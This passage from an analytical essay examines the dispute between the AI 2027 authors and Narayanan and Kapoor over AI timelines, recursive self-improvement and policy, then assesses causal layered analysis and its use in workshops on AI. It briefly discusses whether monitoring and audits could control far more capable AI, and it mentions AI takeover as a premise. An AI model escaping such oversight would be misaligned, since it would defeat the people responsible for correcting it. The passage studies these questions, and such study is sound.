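| 10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | None stated |
| 11. Rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous | Whether automating AI research would cause rapid improvement |

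The wording makes some of this agreement look stronger than it is. The first two claims follow almost directly from the definition of strong AGI. The third and most of the fourth concern what may happen, so people can agree to them whether they give an outcome a 15% or an 80% chance. The forecasts behind the fourth claim differ widely. Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

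The article gives no probabilities, so its forecasts can't be scored properly, and some of the wording is loose. Both teams expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to "independently discover new science", but the article doesn't specify how much human help a discovery could involve and still count as independent. Opponents can also agree on a forecast and both be wrong, as experts and superforecasters were about AI benchmarks in the 2022 tournament.

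The authors' failure to find near-term disagreements is more informative. It matches the tournament results, where the people most and least worried about AI also made similar short-run forecasts, and it means the next few years may not settle this dispute either. The authors said they were working on metrics that would distinguish the two futures early. But they had not agreed on what evidence would change anyone's mind, which is the main thing an adversarial collaboration is supposed to establish. A reader asked them about this in the comments.

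The authors were also self-selected. They had debated one another for months and were on good terms, and people who agree to write an article about common ground probably expect to find some. The article names only three of the five *AI 2027* authors as participants, leaving out Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander had contributed to the AI 2027 team's main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor.

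### Why each team thinks the dispute persists

Narayanan and Kapoor describe their view as a worldview, and attribute the difficulty of discussing it partly to how worldviews work. In their April essay, they argue that a worldview's assumptions, vocabulary, reading of the evidence and methods reinforce one another. They gave examples of how this makes discussion hard in a guide to the essay, published in September 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. The AI 2027 team kept asking them what the world would look like in 2035 or 2045, and considered their lack of a scenario a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that such scenarios are meaningful only within the AI 2027 team's worldview. In their own, they said, the distant future depends too much on human and political choices to describe in advance.

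Another example is Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander objected that there is no reason to expect evolution on the savanna to have brought human forecasters to the limit of what is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that by human ability they meant what people can do with their tools, including AI, rather than with their brains alone. This misunderstanding is partly about a definition, but clearing it up leaves the harder problem of how to test the prediction. If better AI also improves the humans it competes with, a test needs a rule about which tools the humans may use.

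They also argue that there is no easy middle ground. The two positions rest on different accounts of how technology affects society, so combining pieces of each may produce an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". For the same reason, they think that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong.

Elsewhere in the guide, though, they say that their arguments about the economy and about safety hardly overlap, and that a reader can coherently accept one set without the other. Someone could therefore expect AI to spread slowly through the economy and still doubt that people can control advanced AI without solving alignment. That looks like a middle position, which suggests that the parts of their worldview are less tightly connected than they claim.

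In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, AI Futures Project's reply to the essay, the AI 2027 team gives a different explanation, calling the biggest disagreement "paradigmatic". The team expects that within two to ten years, AI systems will do the research that produces better AI systems. In the team's view, this loop of recursive self-improvement would produce AI capable enough to make Narayanan and Kapoor's estimates of what AI can't do irrelevant.

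This belief affects most of the other disputed points. Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulation and habit to slow adoption. The AI 2027 team answers that AI companies adopt their own tools at once, and that superintelligent AI could help them get past bureaucratic obstacles elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor want to control AI with monitoring, audits and limited access. The AI 2027 team expects those methods to work on systems near human level but fail on much more capable ones. Someone who changed their mind about the loop would probably change several other answers too, much as a belief about civilizational competence could affect several of Carlsmith's premises.

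The two teams disagree about what the crux is. AI Futures Project calls self-improvement the key point and is surprised that the essay treats it as a side issue. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the cruxes Alexander identifies are quite different from the ones they see. In their view, improving an AI's technical design can't remove obstacles outside the AI, such as the need to experiment on people and institutions. Two well-informed analyses of the same dispute found different assumptions beneath it, which is a poor result on the test of repeatability.

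The teams also disagree about how AI is being used now. AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, but for tasks that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Asking one sample of doctors the same detailed questions would resolve much of this disagreement. But Narayanan and Kapoor observe that each side seems to become more certain of its interpretation as more evidence on adoption comes out.

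A deeper disagreement is about what can justify a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI catastrophe has neither a useful reference class nor a precise model, so estimates of it are too unreliable to guide policy. AI Futures Project replies that people worry about nuclear war even though estimates of it have similar problems. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 below 16% and another quarter above 40%.

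The reply also compares the dispute to early March 2020, when the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about COVID-19. "Growthers" extrapolated the rising curve of cases, while "base-raters" relied on the fact that the world usually doesn't change very quickly. If the same difference in outlook underlies the dispute over AI, it is a worldview assumption in the full sense, because it affects other subjects too. But this is one example, chosen after the growthers had turned out to be right. Evidence of how members of both teams judged the virus at the time would be more convincing.

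### Whether the loop is an empirical question

Part of the disagreement about self-improvement is about how much AI speeds up AI research, which people can measure. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead use such measurements to predict the arrival of an "Automated Coder". AI reaches this milestone when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Their simplest model starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programming, and assumes that the amount above 1 grows exponentially. If uplift is u₀ today and the amount above 1 doubles every T years, then after t years it is

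u(t) = 1 + (u₀ − 1) × 2^(t/T).

Estimates of today's coding uplift from AI vary widely. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. An internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026 had a geometric mean of 4. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for AI research labor, a broader category than coding. Kokotajlo's median for coding was 2.

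The model is very sensitive to this starting value, which exceeds 1 by 0.04 at the bottom of METR's range and by 3 in the Anthropic survey. That is a 75-fold difference, or a little over six doublings. If this excess doubled every six months (an invented figure), the Automated Coder would arrive about three years earlier with the survey's value than with METR's lowest. Staff could easily overestimate their own productivity, so better measurement would help a great deal.

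Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 is for coding, which is only one part of research, so it would imply a much smaller multiplier on overall algorithmic progress. In March 2027 of the scenario, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed, yet its algorithmic progress is only four times faster, because experiments still need computing power and returns to extra coding diminish. OpenBrain's AI doubles the pace of its algorithmic progress shortly before January 2027, so with a much smaller multiplier, reality was probably behind the scenario in August 2026. The AI 2027 team therefore believes in bottlenecks too, and some of the dispute is over their size.

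Measurements of uplift can show how quickly research is moving, but fast research doesn't guarantee that AI will go far beyond humans. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out in *AI 2027* that a multiplier of 100 also brings researchers to the limits of an approach 100 times sooner. If humans would have reached those limits in five to ten years, AI would reach them in about 18 to 36 days.

The AI 2027 team has treated the speed of research as an empirical question and has changed its forecasts in both directions. Between April and November 2025, Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI moved from 2028 to 2030. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. In the comments on that update, someone replying on the team's behalf said that evidence of a solid trend in coding uplift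 could change the forecast again.

AI Futures Project hasn't always been so open to unwelcome results. When a 2025 study found that AI made programmers less productive, the team wrote that this "only adds to our argument", because it showed how fast people adopt AI even when it doesn't help them. That may be a fair point about adoption, but the team should also have treated the finding as evidence against a research speed-up.

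In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor note that AI development already relies heavily on AI, and they predict that automation will increase gradually rather than lead to sudden self-improvement. They add that their argument about slow impact would hold even if research on AI methods became arbitrarily fast. The twofold or fourfold uplift in the 2026 figures therefore gives them little reason to change their minds. OpenAI's 2026 report on how its own researchers use coding agents, which Willison (2026) highlights, also gives them little reason to do so, because both views are consistent with a technology company quickly adopting its own product.

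Both teams also expect continuous growth, but AI 2027 expects it to be much steeper. AI Futures Project compares this growth to the face of Mount Everest, which has no sudden jumps but is steeper than anyone would want to ski.

In a footnote to their guide, however, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong "if RSI (recursive self-improvement) is achieved". By the usual definition, that makes RSI a crux for them too, though they don't say how much it would change their view or what would count as achieving it. AI systems already do a growing share of the work on their successors, so two people could look at the same company in 2027 and disagree about whether it had achieved RSI.

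The worldview assumption seems to concern what happens next if the loop does produce a much more capable AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to run into the same institutions, shortages of data and need for real-world trials that slowed electricity and self-driving cars. The AI 2027 team expects it to find ways around them. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, but the AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and sees no reason why future AI should need more practice than they do. Each team is choosing a different past case as the relevant one, and measuring coding speed can't settle which is right.

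Later events could settle the dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into a warning system for when agents become capable enough to transform particular fields. They say that crossing those thresholds would put their claims about outside barriers under much more strain. If whole industries then reorganized within a year or two, their comparison of AI to electricity would look wrong. If change instead stayed slow for decades, that would count heavily against AI 2027. So the dispute may be hard to settle now but not deep in Fogelin's sense.

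### Agreement on policy without agreement on forecasts

The article does best on the test of recognition, because each team approved a text that described both positions. That is better evidence than one side's summary of the other. There is no sign that the article narrowed the gap in forecasts. The AI 2027 team had moved its dates for strong AGI later by November 2025, but the article attributes this to events and improvements in the team's model, and doesn't mention persuasion.

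The joint article's main achievement was to put shared policies on record, though most of them were not new. Narayanan and Kapoor's April essay had already recommended transparency requirements, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government as useful whatever happens with AI. AI Futures Project replied that many of these proposals matched its own, and called the pair "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents". A joint statement is still useful to legislators because it shows that experts don't have to settle their argument about superintelligence before anyone can write a disclosure rule.

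Both teams can support such policies without compromising because each has its own reason to want them. Disclosure by AI companies would give the AI 2027 team early warning of a secret jump in capabilities, and would give Narayanan and Kapoor better evidence about how AI behaves as people put it to use.

The joint article leaves out the policies on which the two teams disagree because their forecasts differ. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to promote competition, including through openly released models, which they admit could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They object to licensing the development of powerful models. AI Futures Project denies wanting to ban open models while leaving companies alone, but it supports regulating what large AI companies can do and treaties in which countries agree to slow down. According to its list of posts, it published tentative proposals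 for US regulation in August 2026, titled "How to pace the US frontier". Whether pacing is worthwhile depends heavily on whether the loop is coming, so a legislator deciding on it would need an answer to that question, which the joint article could not give.

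## Causal layered analysis: how it works and how reliable it is

The two teams behind the 2025 joint article described their dispute as a clash of worldviews or paradigms, but neither had a procedure for working out what a worldview contains. Causal layered analysis (CLA) is such a procedure. Sohail Inayatullah developed it in the late 1980s within futures studies, the academic study of how people imagine and try to shape the future. His *Causal Layered Analysis* (1998) divides what people say about an issue into four layers: the litany, social causes, worldview, and myth or metaphor.

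The method grew out of arguments in the political science department at the University of Hawaii, where Inayatullah was a student. According to Inayatullah (2009), a handbook chapter also called *Causal Layered Analysis*, one group there wanted research on the future to use more data. Another group were poststructuralists, who follow thinkers such as the French philosopher Michel Foucault in studying how people's categories came to seem natural and who benefits from them. For example, a poststructuralist would ask why researchers forecast population growth rather than, say, levels of consumption.

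Inayatullah wanted to turn this kind of questioning into a method that a group could follow, but he disliked its implication that every way of framing an issue is equally valid, which leaves nobody a reason to prefer one to another. To avoid this, he drew on the work of P. R. Sarkar, an Indian spiritual teacher who described the mind as a series of shells, with deeper truths in the inner ones, and arranged CLA's layers from shallow to deep. The content of the layers comes more from the futurist Richard Slaughter, who had divided futures research into popular work, problem-solving, and work on how people know what they claim to know.

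CLA is meant to help people imagine futures that their usual assumptions had ruled out, so that they can choose one and plan for it. Inayatullah says it doesn't predict the future. Forecasters define an event precisely so that they can make a numerical forecast, but Inayatullah prefers to "undefine" the future by asking why people are forecasting that event.

### The four layers

At every layer the analyst asks what the problem is, what would solve it, who could solve it, and where people discuss it in those terms. *Causal Layered Analysis A Four-Level Approach to Alternative Futures* (Inayatullah, 2019) gives the example of a state library whose staff were rethinking its purpose.

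The litany is the official or most familiar account of an issue, made up of statistics, trends and headlines that people rarely question or connect. It appears mostly in the news, and people who talk this way tend to expect the government to fix the problem. At the library, the litany was the number of books lent, because the budget depended on it.

At the layer of social causes, or systemic layer, the analyst asks what produces those numbers. The explanations are economic, political or historical, and typically come from policy institutes and newspaper opinion pages. People may dispute the data here, but they accept how others have framed the issue. The solutions often involve partnerships, such as between government and business. The library's system consisted of books in categories that librarians controlled, with funding from government budgets.

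The worldview layer holds the assumptions that make such a system seem reasonable to the people in it. The analyst tries to identify them and asks how someone with different assumptions would describe the same problem. *Patterns of Patterns* (Corneli, Murphy and colleagues, 2021), which uses CLA to study how designers record and share solutions, gives philosophy and critical theory as typical texts for this layer. The library's worldview was that experts should be in charge. This layer covers more than worldview assumptions in the sense used so far, since it can include a group's interests or political ideology.

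Myths and metaphors are the stories, images and sayings that give a worldview its emotional force, often without anyone noticing. The analyst asks what picture people have in mind when they think about the issue. Artists, storytellers, and writers of proverbs and advertising slogans often work at this layer. The librarians' metaphor for themselves was "keeper of the collection".

Inayatullah gives some rules of thumb for deciding which layer a remark belongs to, using water shortages as the example. Claims that are easy to check, such as a warning of local shortages within three years, belong to the litany. A complaint that the government should manage water better is systemic, because it names an actor and a remedy. A demand for a "Left-Green" system in place of a market expresses a worldview, because it is sweeping, hard to verify and usually not open to negotiation. The idea that God gave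 people the earth to use as they wish is a myth.

These rules are usable but rough. The belief about God could just as easily be classed as a worldview, and Inayatullah acknowledges that people often confuse those two layers.

### From an old metaphor to a new one

A CLA workshop usually takes half a day to a day and suits groups of about five to a few dozen people. It works best after another exercise has produced more ideas about the future than the group can handle. The facilitator explains the four layers and goes through past cases. The group may then play a game to become familiar with the method, in which the people at each table speak for one layer.

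The analysis itself starts from the current litany and works downward. At the library, this meant going from the count of loans to the people who controlled the shelves and the money, then to the authority of experts, and finally to the image of the keeper. The group then looked for a new metaphor and chose "innovator in the gardens". From there it worked back up, filling in the other layers to match:

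| Layer | Current library | New library |
|---|---|---|
| Litany | Budget depends on books lent | Budget depends on how many people come |
| Social causes | Librarians control the categories, governments set the budget | Workshops, 3D printing and virtual programs alongside books and e-books |
| Worldview | Experts are in charge | People curate and create together |
| Myth or metaphor | Keeper of the collection | Innovator in the gardens |

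The policies that follow from the metaphor are in the top two rows. The "gardens" are places to experiment, and a budget that depends on visitors would reward the library for drawing people to them. Inayatullah thinks the best analyses make this kind of link, from a new metaphor to a change in the system and then to a new headline or measurable target. Some groups run out of time and stop at the metaphor. The library's staff felt the exercise had revived the library, though Inayatullah doesn't say whether its funders changed the funding formula.

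The game can also bring out beliefs that people would not normally volunteer. In one session to develop a government policy on working from home, several participants revealed that they thought workers were lazy and should stay in the office.

A simpler version called mapping is more relevant to a dispute like the one over AI risk. The analyst fills in the four layers separately for each side and doesn't have to look for a shared future. In a project on alcohol and drug policy, the map had four columns, one for each group. The police, whose worldview was security, watched crime figures, and their metaphor was "clean sheets". Scientists who expected medicine to solve the problem watched hospital admissions and hoped for a "magic bullet". The minister counted critical newspaper articles and preferred the problem "out of sight, out of mind". Rights activists looked at safety data and asked what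 works.

If this map is right, the groups disagreed even about which numbers described the problem. Similarly, the concerned and skeptical camps in the 2023 project on AI risk wanted answers to different questions.

### What "causal" means

Inayatullah has made different claims about how the layers relate, and these claims need different evidence. In an article for a general audience, Inayatullah (2014) writes that "each subsequent level below reveals a deeper cause". But Inayatullah (1998) says that the way people talk about an issue can not only cause it but also "constitute" it.

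If a worldview causes a problem, changing the worldview should change the problem. Participants in a 1993 workshop on traffic in Bangkok made a claim of this kind. The litany was congestion and pollution, and the obvious systemic cause was a lack of roads. At the worldview layer, participants blamed the belief that bigger is better and that cities are better than the countryside, which they traced to colonialism. They concluded that Thailand should decentralize its economy so that people would not feel they had to leave home. The belief would add to Bangkok's traffic if it drew people to the city, which researchers could test by asking people why they moved there.

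A worldview constitutes a problem when it is the reason that something counts as a problem. Suppose the library's loans fell by a fifth. A keeper of the collection would see this as a failure, but someone who thought of the library as a garden might not care, as long as people still came. The worldview didn't make the loans fall. To support the claim that a worldview constitutes a problem, the analyst only has to show that people with a different worldview see the same figures and aren't troubled by them.

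A weaker possibility is that the metaphor just makes the rest easier to understand. "Keeper of the collection" may be a good summary of how the old library worked without having influenced anyone.

Even where there is real causation, the system could be shaping the metaphor. A library that is funded for lending books has a good reason to think of itself in terms of its collection, so the funding formula may have produced the metaphor. Inayatullah partly accepts this, since he says a new narrative needs changes in the system to support it. But if a library changes its metaphor and its funding together, nobody can tell which change made the difference.

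Inayatullah's example of medical mistakes shows how easily an analysis can leave out a causal link. The litany is that these mistakes contribute to more than 100,000 deaths a year in the United States. The systemic causes include long working hours, badly designed hospitals and poor communication. At the worldview layer, Inayatullah points to modern medicine's practice of breaking problems into parts, which makes it worse at connecting with patients, who then look for care elsewhere.

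That may be true, but it explains why patients leave, not why mistakes kill them. The metaphor he puts beneath it, "the doctor is always right", suggests a better link, because a nurse who believes this may notice an error and say nothing. An analyst would still need evidence that this happens, but could easily skip that step because the usual picture of CLA, an iceberg, already shows each layer resting on the one below.

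*Duck, You Sucker! Causal Layered Analysis and Philosophy of Science*, a post on a University of Turku blog, raises the related question of whether explanations at the systemic layer are evidence for a worldview, or whether the analyst must have the worldview in place before finding any explanations. If both are true of the same explanations, the analysis is circular.

### Riedy's criticism and the integral version

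In *An Integral extension of causal layered analysis*, Chris Riedy, a researcher at the University of Technology, Sydney, objected that the order of the layers confuses several different things. He starts from the integral theory of the American writer Ken Wilber. In this theory, one can look at anything from the outside or the inside, and as an individual or as part of a group. The four combinations, called "quadrants", are behavior, systems, individual psychology and culture. Wilber also holds that people and societies develop through levels within each quadrant, and that they can be further along in some respects, such as reasoning, than in others, such as morals.

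CLA's layers don't fit this scheme neatly. The litany and social causes both describe behavior and systems from the outside, and differ mainly in how sophisticated the description is. Worldviews and myths both belong to culture. So an analyst who goes from social causes to worldviews has moved from behavior and systems to culture, but hasn't necessarily gone deeper, because, as Riedy points out, people can analyze culture superficially too.

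Riedy concludes that CLA favors cultural explanations. To study how societies will respond to climate change, Riedy would give equal weight to emissions trends, low-carbon technology, people's personal values and the ways of talking that hold back action. CLA is also of little use when one person's psychology matters a great deal. For example, a powerful politician may be blocking climate policy more because of their own history than because of any story their party shares.

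Riedy's proposed remedy is an "integral CLA", which would drop the idea that myths are deeper than systems. Analysts would examine all four quadrants, each at several levels of development. Three levels might be enough for many purposes: people mainly concerned with themselves, people who identify uncritically with their society, and people who can step back from it. Riedy sees an advantage in being able to call the more developed and inclusive worldviews preferable, but adds that these initial ideas may not work in practice.

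The criticism is convincing even to someone with no interest in Wilber. The superforecasters who scored Carlsmith's premises may have doubted a permanent AI takeover because they held a deep story about human resilience, or because they knew how societies had handled past disasters. The first explanation is not inherently more fundamental than the second.

The remedy looks worse than the problem, though. Four quadrants with three levels each make twelve categories, so analysts have more to disagree about than they do with four layers. And if an analyst told one side in the AI debate that its worldview was less developed than the other's, that side would reject the description, and the analysis would fail the test of recognition.

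Inayatullah (2010), in *Theory and practice in transformation*, replied that Riedy had judged CLA in integral theory's terms, which were bound to make CLA look inferior. He listed five errors. Riedy had mixed up two Indian traditions, Vedanta and Tantra, and had wrongly taken poststructuralists to deny that people have a subjective self. Riedy had also overlooked the use of CLA on individuals, had treated it as a purely cultural method when its users move through all the layers, and had not drawn on experience of running it with groups. Inayatullah concluded that the two approaches did not need to compete, because people could use both for different purposes.

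The point about individuals is fair, since Inayatullah's later guide describes someone under pressure who replaced the metaphor "running out of time" with "making time" and reorganized their days to match. The complaint about culture is weaker, because Riedy reports that Inayatullah himself classed CLA as a cultural method within the integral framework.

Even if Riedy made all five errors, Inayatullah would still need a reason to call a metaphor deeper than a budget. He has not been consistent about how much depth matters. The 1998 paper says CLA does not privilege any layer. The 2009 chapter, responding to a similar criticism from the futurist Peter Bishop, says CLA does place a "higher" value on depth. But it adds that an analyst who stays at the bottom and ignores the system is heading for disaster.

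### Evidence that a layer is real

The philosopher Veli Virmajoki of the University of Turku thinks that the exchange between CLA's defenders and the integral theorists produced "a lot of heat but little light". He asks more practical questions in *The shining*, published in March 2026. An analyst typically uses some interviews or documents to claim that a myth shapes a worldview, which in turn limits the futures people can imagine. How does the analyst know that these layers structure anyone's thinking? When the analyst names a worldview, what in the social world does the name refer to? What evidence could show that one metaphor shapes a group's thinking?

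Virmajoki doesn't mean these questions to refute CLA, which is the article's main example because its aims and concepts are unusually clear. Virmajoki argues that people should judge a method by whether it serves its goal. CLA's inability to produce precise forecasts doesn't count against it, because it wasn't designed to produce them.

By the same standard, a method can work well for one goal and poorly for another. The library workshop succeeded if giving up the "keeper of the collection" metaphor helped the staff plan, even if the metaphor had never guided anyone's decisions. But an assumption can explain why two groups give different estimates of AI risk only if the people in those groups hold it and it affects their estimates. So even a good record of helping organizations plan is little evidence that CLA can explain a disagreement.

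### Would two analysts find the same layers?

Bishop and Dzidic (2014), in *Dealing with Wicked Problems*, make the case for CLA in psychology, as a qualitative method for taking apart complex social issues. If researchers want to use it on interviews or documents, they can measure at least part of its reliability. Two people separately assign each statement to a layer and then compare their answers. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa,

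κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose two coders sort 100 statements. Each puts 40 in the litany, 40 under social causes, 15 under worldview and 5 under myth, and they agree on 70 of the 100. Chance alone would produce agreement on 34.5%, so kappa is about 0.54, which many researchers would call moderate. But all 70 agreements could be about the litany and social causes, with none about worldview or myth, the layers that matter for finding hidden assumptions. Researchers would need to report agreement for each layer separately.

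They would also need to check whether the coders agree on what they found in a passage, because two people might both mark it as containing a metaphor but name different metaphors.

Inayatullah writes that the layers overlap, that arguing about what goes where "defeats the purpose of the layers", and that if a discussion doesn't fit them, the facilitator should help the group create new categories. This is sensible advice for a workshop, where the aim is fresh thinking, but researchers can't compare two coders' results if each coder is free to invent categories.

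His list of common mistakes also suggests that agreement would be hard to reach. Besides confusing worldviews with metaphors, people confuse metaphors with headlines, because headline writers like catchy phrases. Doctoral students and younger professors who use CLA in their research sometimes mix up the levels too. These are one experienced facilitator's impressions, not measurements, but he has good reason to think well of the method.

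Two of Inayatullah's early cases, both from Southern Cross University in Australia, come closest to a repeat. In 1994, academics in one faculty discussed falling enrollments and arrived at two competing metaphors, the university as a prison and as a garden of knowledge. Later, the university's senior managers discussed a cut in government funding, and at the deepest layer they talked about rethinking money and exchange. Inayatullah called this the least satisfying of all his analyses so far, because the managers found it nearly impossible to set aside the administrative way of thinking their jobs depended on.

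The two groups had different jobs and slightly different questions, so their different answers don't show that the method is unreliable. In a fair test, researchers would randomly split one group between two facilitators who didn't confer, and check whether the same assumptions emerged. This would also help show how much the results depend on the facilitator. Gardens appear as the hopeful metaphor at both the university and the state library, which might reflect a facilitator's taste or just the general popularity of gardens.

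### Recognition, prediction and effect

CLA has an advantage on the test of recognition when participants choose their own metaphors, as the librarians did, but not when people speak for others. In the CLA game, participants often play a stakeholder who isn't in the room. A project on cybersecurity similarly summed up citizens' attitude as "see no evil, hear no evil" and said that privacy advocates regarded the national strategy as "a fairy tale". Many citizens would probably object to that description of them, though privacy advocates might well accept theirs.

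Inayatullah says that a good metaphor needs no explanation, and that facilitators should politely stop anyone who starts to explain one in detail. This keeps a workshop moving, but it could make recognition harder to judge, because two people can accept the same metaphor and mean different things by it. Someone studying a disagreement would therefore want to hear the explanation.

Some CLA findings do lead to predictions. Inayatullah describes a national bank that planned to set up a center of excellence for knowledge. During the workshop, participants realized they believed that success at the bank depended on "who you know" rather than what you know. He inferred that any such center would stop working properly over time. This prediction is useful because it could turn out to be wrong. Researchers could test it by measuring the same belief at several organizations before they open similar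 centers, then comparing how well the centers do.

The 1998 paper and the 2019 guide describe what groups concluded and sometimes what they planned to do next. Inayatullah also says that people who apply CLA to their own lives often report feeling less cynical and helpless. Neither work measures participants before and after a workshop, or compares them with similar people who spent the day in ordinary discussion. Corneli and colleagues combined CLA with two other methods to run a research seminar, and acknowledge that their evidence for the combination is only anecdotal.

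Researchers could measure a workshop's effect on a dispute over forecasts without much difficulty. They could ask participants for their probabilities before the workshop, at the end and some months later, along with their guesses about what the other side would say. If the probabilities stayed the same but the guesses improved, the workshop would have helped participants understand each other without bringing their forecasts closer together. A comparison group that argued for the same number of hours would show whether the four layers had added anything.

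Inayatullah agrees that academic work needs more rigor than a workshop, where the goal is a moment of insight. For the bank, he says, a researcher would have to interview the board and other stakeholders, and use surveys to find out which metaphor resonates most. That would be an improvement, but people can like a metaphor that doesn't influence what they think. A better test would be an experiment in which researchers present the same facts to two randomly assigned groups, using a different metaphor for each, and see whether the groups' estimates differ.

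## Published uses of causal layered analysis on AI

Futures researchers have used CLA on AI several times, mostly to help people imagine living and working with it. Their work shows what sort of material CLA produces about AI, and how much that material can depend on how a facilitator sets up the session, though they weren't trying to explain why experts disagree about catastrophe.

Elissa Farrow, a researcher at the University of the Sunshine Coast in Australia, applied causal layered analysis (CLA) to 5,000 years of history in *To Augment Human Capacity* (2019). She connected the origins of AI to people's drive to extend their abilities and gain an advantage. Farrow has also used CLA with groups.

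### Two workshops in Bangkok

*Organisational Artificial Intelligence Future Scenarios* (Farrow, 2020) reports on two workshops at a futures conference in Bangkok. Fifteen delegates aged 24 to 69 volunteered, though not all came to both sessions. Only three had formal experience with AI in an organization. They discussed what organizations might look like in 2038 and what AI would mean for leaders and teams, and Farrow recorded more than 180 of their contributions. The workshops followed Inayatullah's Six Pillars, a sequence of exercises in which CLA is one step.

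In the first workshop, participants listed possible futures and voted anonymously for the one they preferred. The list included "Human extinction – no human organisations" and humans becoming jealous of the attention AI gets. A future in which AI does the jobs people don't want won the vote. Farrow doesn't report how likely participants thought extinction was.

The second workshop included 40 minutes of CLA on the team of 2038. The only condition was that humans and AI would be working together in it. Participants came up with more than 40 items, including these:

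| Layer | Some of the entries |
|---|---|
| Litany | "Robot does surgery", "AI singularity reached" |
| System | Taxes on robots, universal basic income, rights for AI |
| Worldview | "AI and human equal value in a team" |
| Myth or metaphor | "We will become the laptop", "AI run amok", "best robot friend forever" |

The group then acted out a scenario in which two people played humans relaxing, while others played AI systems that beeped and buzzed at each other in binary. One of the AI systems translated for the humans, telling them that work was on track and it was time to "deepen relaxation and higher thinking". The group called this future "many languages one team" and used the robot best friend as its image.

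Based on the two workshops, Farrow recommended that leaders be ready to give up some of their power. He also recommended that organizations widen their idea of diversity to include machine colleagues and introduce AI through guided experiments rather than a rigid process. The friend metaphor supports the wider idea of diversity. The recommendation to use guided experiments doesn't depend on a metaphor, since, as Farrow points out, many organizations already introduce new software that way.

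Farrow's sorting of the entries raises a problem for anyone who wants to use CLA on the risk debate. Most items in the bottom layer are labeled as either metaphors or myths, and the myths include AI running amok, AI taking over teams and everyone losing their jobs. A myth in CLA needn't be false, but a concerned AI researcher would mean some of these literally, as forecasts, and might well object to the label. The singularity, usually understood as runaway progress once AI can improve itself, is in the litany with the headlines. A second analyst could easily have listed the singularity as a myth and put the other claims in the litany.

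The setup may also have influenced the answers. The program began with an overview of Farrow's earlier historical work, including the idea that technology augments people. Participants then talked mostly about AI augmenting people rather than replacing them, and it is hard to know whether they would have done so without the overview. Farrow acknowledges that 15 people are too few for a detailed empirical study, and that the friendly setting produced more optimism than a larger group might have shown.

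"Best robot friend forever" doesn't fit either side of the expert debate well. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* agree that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and few people would treat a best friend that way.

Farrow's summary of the chosen future includes the metaphor "market garden". Garden metaphors also came out of Inayatullah's university and library workshops, making three in the published cases. Farrow facilitated this one, so Inayatullah's own fondness for gardens can't be the whole explanation, though people trained in the same method may pick up the same images.

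### A larger group in Australia

In the largest study, *Extending the Participant's Voice to Guide Artificial Intelligence Transformation Using Futures Methodology* (2021), Farrow had 110 participants in three workshops describe what AI would not do. They produced 65 "user stories", short statements that software teams use to record what people need from a product. Farrow analyzed the stories with CLA and developed guiding principles for teams that introduce AI. In Bangkok, the participants had worked through the layers themselves.

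*Determining the human to AI workforce ratio* (Farrow, 2022) apparently draws on the same three workshops and describes the participants in more detail. Of the 110 participants, 81 worked in government, including 70 at a single local authority. Three-quarters of the 110 were directly involved with AI at work, so the sample was not made up mainly of futurists. Participants worked from a definition under which AI might "have complete sentience by 2040", so their answers show how they reasoned about that scenario, not whether they expected it.

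For this part of the research, Farrow used another method, the Futures Wheel, in which a group puts a scenario at the center of a page and traces its consequences outward. The five scenarios ranged from an organization with no AI to one with no humans. Participants marked 23 consequences to avoid for the all-human organization and 19 for the all-AI one. They also found more consequences to encourage in the all-human organization, 16 against 11. The higher number of consequences to avoid could mean they were more worried about having no AI than about having no people, or they may just have had more to say about the all-human organization.

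The laptop metaphor reappears in Farrow's description of the AI-led organization as "The human becomes the laptop", credited to earlier research. If participants in Australia had then offered the same image, that would not have independently replicated the Bangkok result, because the researcher had carried the image from one study to the next.

### Milojević and Inayatullah on life with AI

Inayatullah has also applied CLA to AI, with the futures researcher Ivana Milojević. Their article *Love, Power, and Spirit* (Milojević and Inayatullah, 2026) combines personal essays with scenarios and recollections of workshops they have led. Milojević, who used to distrust technology, writes that ChatGPT won her over because it removed much of the disadvantage of not being a native English speaker. Inayatullah first wrote about legal rights for robots in 1988.

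People in Milojević and Inayatullah's workshops have described AI as a "surveillance monster", a "bureaucratic assistant", a "guardian angel" and a "liberator of souls". Participants at one workshop in Thailand imagined a holographic AI Buddha that would offer mindfulness and moral guidance. Milojević and Inayatullah interpreted this as a vision of AI extending compassion instead of capitalism. A year later, Inayatullah and a programmer built a digital Buddha that gives personal and policy advice based on Buddhist texts. The article is good evidence that people tell these stories about AI, but it doesn't report how many people attended the workshops or how often each metaphor came up, so we can't tell from it which stories are common.

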